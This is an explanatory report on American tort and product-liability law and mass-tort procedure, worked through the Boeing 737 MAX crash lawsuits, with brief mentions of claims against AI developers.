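# Boeing and opioid lawsuits as precedents for holding technology companies and AI developers liable

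## What must be proved in a mass-harm lawsuit, and how do courts handle thousands of them?

When a product or a company's conduct hurts many people, they can sue for money, and sometimes governments can too. A mass tort is a large set of such claims over the same product or conduct. Two of the best-known recent American examples are the Boeing and opioid lawsuits. Families of the dead sued Boeing after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Over roughly the same years, every US state and thousands of cities and counties sued Purdue Pharma and other companies that made, distributed or sold opioid painkillers. Lawyers have since brought related claims against social media companies and against AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI that train and release general-purpose AI models.

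Most of the rules behind these suits are older than the products, and a simple invented case can explain them. Dana buys an electric space heater. One night it falls over, keeps running face down on the rug, and starts a fire that burns her arm.

### Negligence

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognized harm to people or property. The most familiar tort is negligence, which is roughly carelessness. To win on it, Dana has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, cause in fact, proximate cause and damage. (Many textbooks count four elements, because they treat the two kinds of cause as one.)

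Duty is easy to prove here. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). The duty does not depend on a contract, so the maker owes it to Dana even if a neighbor gave her the heater.

To prove breach, a plaintiff might show that the maker's engineers watched heaters tip over and scorch the floor in tests, and that the company still sold them without a switch that cuts the power. If rival companies fit such switches, a court will count that heavily against the maker, and it would count a broken safety law even more heavily. Unless a legislature has decided otherwise, courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

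To prove cause in fact, a plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline, compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved reasonably. With a switch, Dana's heater would have shut off on the rug and there would have been no fire. If the fire started in a bad wall socket instead, she loses, however careless the maker was. Some courts accept proof that the breach was a "substantial factor" in the injury, which helps when several causes combine.

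Proximate cause limits how far down the chain of consequences liability runs. If the fire engines block a road and a commuter misses a job interview, that loss would not have happened but for the missing switch, yet a court would almost certainly call it too remote. Proximate cause also gives companies one of their better defenses when another person's act comes between the product and the injury. If Dana's lodger kicked the heater over in a rage, the maker will argue that the lodger caused the fire. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse the company only if it could not have foreseen the misuse. They also warn that foreseeability is a pliable idea, and that some courts have protected gun makers even when anyone could have foreseen the misuse.

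Damage, finally, is the burn. Courts are more reluctant when the only loss is money, such as a shop's missing revenue.

### Product liability

Proving carelessness means proving what people inside a company knew and did, which is hard from outside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), courts eased that burden from the 1960s on by adopting strict liability for defective products, though many states passed laws from the 1980s on that limited what injured people could recover. Under strict liability, Dana doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect actually and proximately caused her injury. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can often bear the cost of an injury better than the injured person can.

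Most of the argument is then about the word "defective". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, recognizes three kinds of defect. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, reproduces its wording. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, even if the maker took all possible care. Dana's heater would have one if a worker had soldered a wire badly in it but the other million heaters were fine. A design defect, such as the missing switch, is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it. The third kind is a failure to warn, which here would be a leaflet that never mentions rugs.

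Warning claims depend on what the maker could have known. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, limits them to risks that were known, or knowable from generally accepted science, at the time of sale. Causation is also hard to prove in practice, because the maker will argue that Dana threw the leaflet away unread, so a better one would have changed nothing.

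Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) extends this test to any misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, so drying socks on the heater would probably not defeat Dana's claim. Jurors rely on their own sense of what is safe, and California courts generally do not let experts tell them what consumers expect. What scientists knew is irrelevant. The test applies only when everyday experience is enough to judge the design. Technical complexity does not by itself rule out the test, because a passenger who cannot explain flight-control software may still have firm expectations about an airliner.

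The other test, which California calls risk-benefit, weighs a product's risk against its utility. The main question is usually whether the maker could feasibly have used a safer alternative. Suppose the switch costs $2 and the company sold a million heaters, so fitting it to all of them would have cost $2 million. Suppose also that the switch would have prevented 40 fires, which cost their victims an average of $250,000 each, or $10 million in total. On those figures, leaving it out looks indefensible. Real juries seldom get figures this clear, and they also have to consider whether the safer version would have worked less well, for example by shutting off whenever someone nudged the heater.

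States differ on which side must prove this. The Restatement requires a reasonable alternative design, and in many states the plaintiff must produce one, usually by hiring an expensive expert. In California, once Dana shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design was justified. California also lets her use either test, and a product can pass one and fail the other.

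"Strict liability" is therefore a somewhat misleading name. A design claim that depends on what a sensible maker would have done differently is close to a negligence claim. A California appeals court said in 1998 that the two merge in design cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies considerably by state.

Dana can easily show that a heater is a product. Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot have had to argue that it is one. Online services can also invoke Section 230, the US law that shields them from liability as the publisher of what others post.

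### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is usually defined as an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public, not just to an injured person like Dana. *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), by the law professor Leslie Kendrick, traces the claim to medieval England, where the Crown used it to clear obstructions from roads and waterways. The plaintiff today is usually a government, suing on behalf of its people. If the heaters had started 600 fires in one city, the city would argue that they endanger everyone's safety, including that of neighbors who never bought one. It would ask for abatement, a court order to end or clean up the nuisance, which often requires the defendant to pay into a fund. Here the fund might pay for collecting the heaters and for extra fire crews. Courts have split on whether selling a lawful product can be a public nuisance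 at all.

### Damages

Dana herself would ask for damages. Compensatory damages cover her losses, including hospital bills, missed wages and pain, which has no set dollar value and for which juries award very different amounts. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter serious misconduct, and ordinary carelessness is not enough to justify them. A memo showing that an executive turned down the $2 switch after reading about the fires might justify them, which is a large part of why plaintiffs' lawyers work so hard to obtain internal documents. Many states also require stronger proof for punitive damages than for the rest of the case, and appeals courts often reduce punitive awards that are many times the compensatory damages.

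### Thousands of cases before one judge

Suppose 4,000 people with burns sue the heater company in federal courts across forty states. If each court handled its own cases separately, it would collect the same documents, question the same engineers and perhaps reach a different answer about the same switch. Federal law avoids this through multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which a panel of judges sends similar lawsuits to one judge. That judge handles every stage before trial, including the exchange of evidence, disputes over expert witnesses and motions to dismiss. Each plaintiff keeps a separate lawsuit, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone in their position, although many MDLs also contain class actions.

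The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 205,540 lawsuits pending in 162 multidistrict litigations (MDLs) on August 3, 2026. The 21 largest MDLs held 94 percent of those lawsuits. The opioid MDL, before Judge Dan Polster in northern Ohio, still had 2,915, and the MDL on social media and adolescents, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in northern California, had 3,137.

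Suits in state courts stay outside this system, and states have their own arrangements. California uses coordinated proceedings. A judge first decides whether cases from different counties belong together, and the state's chief justice then assigns them to a single trial judge, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Coordination*. That judge has more power than a federal MDL judge, who must normally return a transferred case to its home court for trial unless the parties agree otherwise. The California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure section 404.1* provides for one judge to hear the cases "for all purposes". The California judge can hold the trials anywhere in the state.

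No court can try 4,000 cases one by one, so the judge and the lawyers pick a few for bellwether trials, test trials whose results guide settlement of the others. Suppose six of the heater cases go to trial. Two juries award nothing, and four award between $150,000 and $900,000. These verdicts don't decide any other plaintiff's case, but they give both sides some idea of what a burn like Dana's is worth and how jurors react to the memo. The two sides can use that to draw up a payment grid. The choice of cases matters because six unusually sympathetic plaintiffs would give a poor estimate for the other 3,994.

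Most mass torts that survive the early motions settle. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that a final judgment can take years or even decades. Both sides have reasons to settle. A plaintiff with medical bills may prefer a certain $200,000 now to a possible $900,000 after years of appeals. The company faces legal fees in every case and the chance that a jury will award punitive damages, and investors dislike a liability with no upper bound.

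Federal figures are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. According to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407* (2025), 1,112,750 lawsuits had entered and left MDLs between 1968 and September 2025. The panel had sent only 17,678 of them, about 1.6 percent, back to other courts for trial. Not all the rest settled, since MDL judges dismissed some and tried a few, and one ruling against the plaintiffs' experts can end thousands of cases at once. The total also includes roughly 391,000 lawsuits from a single litigation over 3M's earplugs.

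### Precedents that bind and models that others copy

Because so many of these cases settle, mass torts produce few binding precedents. A binding precedent is a ruling that later courts in the same system must follow, and in practice it comes from an appeals court. If Ohio's supreme court rules on Ohio's law of design defects, every lower court in Ohio must apply the ruling. A California court may find it persuasive or ignore it, since each state has its own tort law. Jury verdicts and trial judges' rulings don't bind later courts. A settlement decides no legal question, and the company that signs it often denies wrongdoing.

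So if the heater company pays $400 million, the next person to sue a different appliance maker still has to prove every element from the beginning. But that person's lawyers gain a complaint that survived a motion to dismiss, experts who have testified before, and a rough idea of what such claims settle for. The earlier case serves as a litigation model, meaning a way of building, grouping and settling claims that others copy by choice.

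Such models can strongly influence later lawsuits. In the 1990s, states sued the tobacco companies in cases centered on public nuisance and reached settlements worth $246 billion. Opioid courts didn't have to follow those settlements, but Kendrick argues that public nuisance was still the template for the opioid suits, whatever other claims they included. In those suits, officials again sued on behalf of the public.

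Most outcomes of the Boeing and opioid cases are of this kind, but there are exceptions, and not all of them favor plaintiffs. Oklahoma settled its opioid claims against Purdue for $270 million, which bound no other court, and won a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson at trial. The state's supreme court later overturned that judgment, and its ruling is the only one of these outcomes that Oklahoma's lower courts must follow.

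## How did crash families build their case against Boeing?

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, and crashed after six minutes, killing all 157. Both planes were almost new Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both, flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The fullest public account of the causes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

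The Lion Air plane had the same fault on a flight the day before it crashed. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, which gave false readings on that flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat realized what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several cockpit warnings in the maintenance log but left out the switches, so the next day's crew had no record of what had worked. On their flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The Ethiopian plane had no known faults, but one of its sensors failed just after takeoff, possibly because a bird hit it, according to AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes*. MCAS activated four times.

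### How MCAS worked and failed

Michael Stumo and Nadia Milleron, whose daughter Samya died on the Ethiopian flight, described the origins of MCAS in their lawsuit, *Complaint at Law* (2019). Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines did not fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled and made it more likely to climb too steeply and stall. Boeing added MCAS to correct this, so that the MAX would feel like the 737s pilots already knew.

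A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of the two on any given flight. If the reading was too high, the software swiveled the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots and without notifying them. Because MCAS never compared the two sensors, a false reading had the same effect as a real stall.

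Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. It had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more control over the stabilizer at low speed, and the version in service could move it 2.5 degrees, according to Stumo and Milleron. MCAS could also reset after each correction by the pilots and act again, and two full cycles could move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed.

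Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

A cockpit alert should also have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX planes because the software activated it only on planes with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert.

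### From the facts to the claims

The early complaints were conventional product-liability suits. In *Estate of Jackson Musoni vs Boeing*, Huguette Debets represented a dead passenger's estate and alleged defective design and inadequate warnings under Illinois law. Stumo and Milleron sued 25 days after the Ethiopian crash. They added claims for negligence, breach of warranty and conspiracy, and sought punitive damages. They also sued Ethiopian Airlines and Rosemount Aerospace, which made the sensor.

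For the design-defect claim, the main fact was the single sensor. A safer alternative was easy to point to, because the second sensor was already on the plane, and Boeing's software fix after the crashes used both. (Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove a defect, but they may admit it if the maker denies that the repair was feasible.)

Stumo and Milleron also relied on aviation rules about backups. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as "major" in normal flight, meaning it might distress people but not kill them, and "hazardous" in an extreme maneuver, meaning it could kill a few. The probability of a major failure has to be below one in 100,000, and a system with that rating can usually depend on one sensor. For a hazardous failure, the limit is one in 10 million, and the system typically needs at least two sensors. Stumo and Milleron argued that MCAS should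 therefore have had a backup even under Boeing's own rating. They added that Boeing had based the rating on the weaker, 0.6-degree version of MCAS.

The failure-to-warn claim was mostly about what Boeing had told pilots and airlines. Boeing had taken MCAS out of the manual, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the sensor alert as if it worked. Pilots moving from the older 737 reported getting 56 minutes of training on an iPad, with nothing about MCAS. On a Lion Air flight the day before the crash, one person had recognized the problem and saved the plane, which was good evidence that a proper warning would have mattered. The claim was weaker for the Ethiopian crash, because Boeing had described MCAS in a message to airlines on November 10, 2018. Those families had to argue that the instructions were still inadequate and that pilots needed proper training.

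The families' negligence claims depended on what Boeing's employees had known and done, and the employees' own documents were damaging. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but conceded that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the tail badly out of position. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told House investigators that when he approved the redesign he did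 not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had taken so long to respond.

The committee also found a motive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. At a meeting in 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring a "greater certification and training impact".

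Even so, most of these documents suggest that employees assumed pilots would cope, which looks more like carelessness than the serious misconduct that punitive damages require. The families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims had a stronger argument, because the Lion Air crash had shown that the assumption was wrong. Boeing's first advisory to pilots after that crash did not name MCAS. In January 2019 the company told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid, and it proposed the lowest level of training, which pilots could complete by reading printed material. On March 1, nine days before the second crash, the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

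In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate is strong evidence that a second crash was foreseeable. But the FAA made the estimate, so plaintiffs would still have had to prove what Boeing knew, and Boeing could have replied that even the FAA had not grounded the plane. The Lion Air families could make little use of this evidence because it all dated from after their relatives' deaths.

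### Where the evidence came from

Stumo and Milleron had seen very few of these documents when they sued. Their lawyers worked mainly from newspaper investigations and early flight data, and made some allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims they expect to prove later. They got at least one point wrong, alleging that Boeing had sold the sensor-disagreement alert as an optional extra. The House committee later established that the alert was supposed to be standard and that Boeing had known for over a year that it didn't work, which was worse for the company.

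Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia supplied the technical facts. Most of what the public knows about Boeing's decisions comes from the House transportation committee, which received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, interviewed two dozen people, and heard from whistleblowers. It published emails and messages, many of them blunt. In one, Boeing's chief technical pilot, who had talked airlines out of simulator training, told a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." Staff of one party wrote the committee's report, and its conclusions are not a court's findings, but Boeing's own employees wrote the messages it quotes.

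The families' lawyers could also demand documents and testimony through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. They had not finished when Boeing accepted liability in the Ethiopian cases in November 2021. An order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2021) then ended discovery about fault and limited any trials to compensation.

Design documents were so useful in this case partly because MCAS was conventional software, with rules that engineers wrote to a specification, and was not trained on data as a language model is. An expert could learn from Boeing's requirements and drawings that MCAS relied on one sensor, how far it could move the tail and what would make it act again, and then explain the defect to a jury. *AI's Wide Open* (Rhue and Washington, 2020) does call MCAS a "faulty AI system", and it may fit the broad definition in US law that the paper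 cites.

### Certification as a defense

Boeing's most obvious defense was that the FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017. Both Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had followed the rules. Compliance is seldom a complete defense, so this probably wouldn't have ended the families' case, but it might have influenced a jury, particularly on punitive damages.

The families argued that Boeing had done much of the certifying itself. The FAA let Boeing employees approve design work on its behalf. The House committee documented four instances in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, they knew about the 10-second simulator test but did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure". The FAA's approval also rested on outdated information. According to Stumo and Milleron, the agency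 did not learn until after the Lion Air crash that MCAS could move the tail 2.5 degrees.

This answer is good but incomplete. The committee acknowledged that some of these omissions broke no FAA rule, and Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. FAA managers had made mistakes too, including overruling the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favor on other safety questions. Stumo and Milleron's conspiracy claim also fits badly with the rest of their case, because they alleged both that Boeing had agreed with the FAA to deceive the public and that Boeing had misled the FAA.

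### Blaming pilots, airlines and suppliers

Others besides Boeing made mistakes. A Florida company had rebuilt the faulty Lion Air sensor, and the mechanic's photographs of the repair showed a different plane. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. Boeing maintained that crews could treat an MCAS failure as a "runaway stabilizer", a known malfunction with a standard procedure.

Pilots objected that an MCAS failure looks different from a runaway stabilizer, in which the tail keeps moving. MCAS stopped when the pilots corrected it and then started again. The captains were also experienced, each with more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Courthouse News Service reported that Ethiopian investigators found the pilots had repeatedly followed Boeing's procedures and still could not save the plane. Any mistakes the crews made were arguably foreseeable, since a Boeing test pilot had struggled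 with the same failure in 2012. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that planes should not contain "inadvertent traps" for pilots.

Much the same reasoning applies to suppliers. Sensors sometimes fail, so a bad sensor does little to excuse a design that lets one bad sensor bring down the plane. When Boeing accepted liability in the Ethiopian cases, it said it blamed nobody else. AviationPros reported that the plaintiffs' claims against Rosemount and its parent, Rockwell Collins, which had supplied the MCAS software, ended at the same time.

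### Chicago or Jakarta

The suits ended up in Chicago because Boeing had its headquarters there at the time, and plaintiffs can generally sue a company where it is based. Stumo and Milleron also argued that executives in Chicago had made the key decisions about the MAX. They could use federal court because they lived in a different state from Boeing and because a treaty covers international air passengers. Some other families preferred Illinois state court, but Boeing could move their cases to federal court. Plaintiffs in an unrelated suit, *Wragge et al v. The Boeing Company* (2021), complained that Boeing routinely did this before plaintiffs could serve it. Since the crash suits were already in one federal district, judges there could combine them without the MDL process.

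Boeing then tried to move the Lion Air cases out of the United States. Less than two months after the crash, its lawyers announced that they would seek dismissal under forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets American courts dismiss a case that a foreign court could hear more conveniently. According to The New York Times' *Boeing Aims to Move Victim Lawsuits Abroad* (2019), the company had already used the doctrine to send suits over two earlier 737 crashes to Indonesia, where courts had not made big companies pay large awards in similar cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that families suing there would also lose the chance of a jury trial and punitive damages.

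The families' lawyers argued that the case belonged in the United States because the FAA had let Boeing certify its own product there, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Judge Thomas Durkin, who was handling the Lion Air suits, had not yet decided in October 2019 but said, "The law is pretty favourable to move this case," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Boeing’s Lion Air crash lawsuits may move to Indonesia* (2019).

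Boeing benefited from the threat of filing its motion even without a ruling. It agreed to mediation but kept the right to file within 10 days if the talks failed, and the families' lawyers told The New York Times that Boeing was using this right to drive down settlements. Dozens of other families never sued Boeing because they had signed away their right to do so. Lion Air employees had wrongly told them that signing was the only way to collect a government-mandated payment of $91,600.

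The families of the Ethiopian crash victims were better placed to keep their suits in the United States. The victims came from more than 30 countries, so no single foreign court was an obvious alternative, and Claims Journal (2021) reported that Boeing agreed in 2021 not to challenge the suits being in Illinois. That concession did not help the plaintiffs in the Wragge suit, two Australian pilots who had breathed toxic fumes on a 737. Their lawyers quoted Boeing's description of the Chicago court as "a proper and convenient forum", but the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* dismissed the case so that the pilots could sue in Australia.

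Two of the Lion Air suits stayed in Chicago, but Boeing won there on a different point. The plane had crashed about 18 miles off the coast, so the Death on the High Seas Act of 1920 applied. In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Chicago held, in *In re Lion Air Flight JT 610 Crash*, that the families could sue only under that act. They therefore could not have a jury trial or claim damages for what the passengers suffered before they died. Unlike the settlements in the other crash suits, this ruling is binding precedent for every federal trial court in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it favors manufacturers.

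## Why did Boeing accept liability, and what did the families receive?

Boeing stopped contesting fault in the Ethiopian Airlines suits in November 2021, before any of them reached a jury. On November 10 the two sides filed a written agreement, called a stipulation, and Judge Jorge Alonso approved it five days later. All but two of the families who had sued signed it. Boeing admitted that it had "produced an airplane that had an unsafe condition" and that this condition was a proximate cause of the families' losses. It agreed to pay compensatory damages, and the families gave up punitive damages.

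### What each side gained

The families no longer had to prove a defect, carelessness or cause, only what each family had lost. Boeing also promised not to blame the pilots or anyone else at trial. FlightGlobal pointed out that in April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had defended the design of MCAS and stressed that pilots could counter it by following procedures.

For many families, the most valuable term was probably Boeing's agreement not to try to move their cases to countries where courts award far less. Only eight of the passengers were US citizens, according to Podhurst Orseck, a plaintiffs' law firm. The agreement also applied Illinois law to everyone's damages, regardless of nationality.

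The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021) shows what Boeing gained by accepting liability. Any trial would cover only compensatory damages, and discovery about fault would end. The stipulation also provided that the "jury shall not hear evidence on issues of liability," so jurors would not learn of the 2012 simulator test or the employees' messages. They would hear Boeing's short admission, and experts would describe the flight and the plane's movements. The families' lawyers could also use flight-recorder data to animate the six minutes in the air.

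A Boeing lawyer later said the company accepted responsibility because the design of MCAS had "contributed to these events" (Fortune, 2025). That was equally true in 2019, so it doesn't explain the timing. By late 2021 the House committee had published its findings, and Boeing would have struggled to persuade a jury that the plane was safe. The families' lawyers were also still taking testimony, and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, argued that the agreement spared Muilenburg and the next chief executive, David Calhoun, from answering questions under oath. Nader also said that Boeing's insurers would pay the compensatory damages, while Boeing itself would have had to pay any punitive damages. If so, Boeing gave up a defense that would probably have failed and avoided any punitive damages.

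The families' claim to punitive damages was uncertain. Illinois did not generally allow them in wrongful-death suits until it changed its law in 2023, so the families would probably have had to persuade the judge to apply another state's law.

### The dispute over the passengers' fear

The agreement left open the expensive question of whether families could claim for what the passengers felt before the plane hit the ground. Two Illinois statutes applied. The Wrongful Death Act compensates relatives for their own losses, including grief. The Survival Act lets a dead person's estate claim what that person could have claimed had they lived. Boeing argued that survival damages must result from a bodily injury, and that the passengers had died on impact without time to suffer from one. It added that no Illinois court had allowed damages for fear before impact in a survival claim.

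The families replied that Boeing had already conceded the point, because the agreement let them present evidence of such distress "as permitted under Illinois law". Judge Alonso read "as permitted" as closer to "if permitted", so Boeing could still contest the point. But he then rejected its argument, in *In re: Ethiopian Airlines Flight ET 302 Crash* (2023). No Illinois decision settled the question, so he had to predict what the state's supreme court would do. He was persuaded by a 1984 case about a Pan American crash in Louisiana, in which a federal appeals court declined to divide an ordeal into the parts before and after impact. Jurors could infer terror from the plane's movements, which "rose and fell, rose again, then plunged". He did exclude speculation about whether anyone felt pain on impact.

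Alonso noted that rulings by federal trial judges do not bind other courts. His ruling still greatly benefited the families whose cases went to trial.

### Settlements and verdicts

Most families settled confidentially with Boeing and never had a trial. In May 2026, Boeing said it had resolved "nearly all" of the claims from both crashes, according to Fortune's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* (2026). By August 2026, juries had set damages for only three of the 157 people killed on the Ethiopian plane.

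Boeing settled many of the cases just before trial. About 70 of the Ethiopian cases were still open in 2023. In July 2025 Boeing settled with Paul Njoroge, who had lost his wife and three children, on the Friday before his trial was due to start (AP, *Boeing settles with a man whose family died*, 2025). It settled three more suits as the first trial opened that November, and the jury considered one victim instead of the two it had expected (AP, *First Civil Trial Over 737 Max Crash in Ethiopia Begins*). A trial date evidently gave families some bargaining power, because a jury's award would be public and Boeing could not control its size.

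That first trial was about Shikha Garg, a newly married consultant for the United Nations Development Programme. Her estate asked the jury for between $80 million and $230 million. Boeing suggested about $12 million and argued that the estate's figures would in effect punish it for an accident when it had already accepted responsibility. The jury awarded $28.45 million, more than twice Boeing's figure but about a third of the lowest sum the estate requested. Boeing then settled the case, and 26 percent interest brought the total to $35.85 million, according to Law360's *Boeing settles first Ethiopian 737 Max damages trial in US federal court* (2025).

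In May 2026 a second jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, whose parents had brought one of the earliest suits. In August a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer with the UN World Food Programme. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) described Ryan's case as one of the last still pending.

The Stumo verdict shows what such a sum consists of. The family's lawyers gave the breakdown, which Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family* (2026) reported:

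- $21 million for what she experienced on the flight
- $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship
- $12 million for the family's grief

So 42 percent of the money was for the kind of suffering that Boeing had tried to exclude in 2023. The breakdown includes nothing for lost income, although the agreement allowed families to claim "loss of economic support". Stumo was 24, and her parents presumably did not depend on her earnings. A family that had lived on the victim's salary could have claimed much more for that loss.

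### The Lion Air cases

Boeing also admitted that a defect in the MAX caused the Lion Air crash. But because that plane crashed into the sea, the Death on the High Seas Act applied. Congress passed the act in 1920 to help bereaved families. Until then, relatives of people who died far from any coast, including those lost on the Titanic, generally had no claim.

The act left the Lion Air families with less than they could have claimed for a death on land. It covers deaths more than three nautical miles from shore and typically limits recovery to financial losses, according to a law firm's summary, Hamilton Miller's *Fall 2024 Marine Newsletter* (2024). In 2000, Congress added compensation for lost care, comfort and companionship in airline crashes. The act still provides nothing for grief or the victim's own suffering, and it rules out punitive damages in these crashes.

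The families of Liu Chandra, an Indonesian businessman, and Andrea Manfredi, an Italian entrepreneur and professional cyclist, challenged these limits. They argued that the plane had begun to pitch and climb erratically while still over land, so they should at least recover damages for what the passengers suffered there. The federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed. Judge Ripple (2024), in *Laura Smith v. Boeing Company*, wrote that it was hard to separate that suffering from what the passengers felt over water minutes later. He also relied on a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *Dooley v. Korean Air Lines*, which held that Congress meant to bar claims for a victim's own losses when the death occurs on the high seas.

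The families lost their bid for a jury trial because, under the act, relatives "may bring a civil action in admiralty", and judges have traditionally decided admiralty cases, which concern events at sea, without juries. Their argument was respectable, since plaintiffs with other maritime claims can often choose an ordinary civil suit with a jury, and Ripple acknowledged that some scholars agreed with them. Relatives can also bring claims under the act in state court, where Chandra's representative had started, but Boeing moved the case to federal court. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in April 2025 (Chiem, 2025, *Justices Won't Hear Lion Air Family's Boeing Jury Trial Bid*). By then only one Lion Air suit was still open.

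The table applies these rules to the Stumo verdict, as if the Ethiopian plane had also come down 18 miles out to sea.

| Part of the award | Stumo verdict | Same loss under the high-seas act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her experience on the flight | $21 million | $0 |
| Loss of companionship | $16.5 million | up to $16.5 million |
| Family's grief | $12 million | $0 |
| Total | $49.5 million | up to $16.5 million |

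The same defect would have cost Boeing at most a third as much, and a judge might well have awarded less for companionship than the jury did. This is only an illustration, because the settlements in both crashes are confidential and outsiders can't compare what the two groups of families received. But settlements tend to follow what a court would probably award, so the act very likely reduced what Boeing had to offer the Lion Air families.

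### Did Boeing buy silence?

Nader, Samya Stumo's great-uncle, made the fullest case against the 2021 agreement in his *Amicus Curiae Submission of Ralph Nader* (2021), which asked Judge Alonso to hold a hearing before approving it. The original complaints, he wrote, had sought compensation, punishment and a public account of what Boeing had done. The agreement provided only compensation, with no guaranteed minimum, and would keep the evidence from discovery secret forever. He also claimed that Boeing had pressured families by threatening to send cases abroad, and that American families "were made to feel guilty" if they held out.

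The families' lawyers took the opposite view, saying the compensation would "serve to hold Boeing fully accountable", according to The Business Standard's *Boeing to compensate victims in Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash*. They were defending their own work, but the deal did spare their clients years of argument over fault and the risk of ending up in a foreign court.

The disagreement comes partly from the families' different positions. Families in Kenya or Ethiopia had a lot to gain from a guaranteed American court and American damages. American families' cases were much less likely to be sent abroad, so they gained less by giving up the same rights. Nader said Boeing had insisted that every family sign, but the agreement went ahead without two of them.

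Critics are partly right that the agreement kept information from the public. The public already knew a great deal about MCAS, because the House committee had published Boeing's internal messages a year earlier, and Boeing's admission was public as well. But the agreement prevented a trial in which the people who had approved the design would have had to explain it under oath, and a jury would have decided whether they had been careless or worse. Because the settlements are confidential, later plaintiffs also can't use them to judge what such claims are worth.

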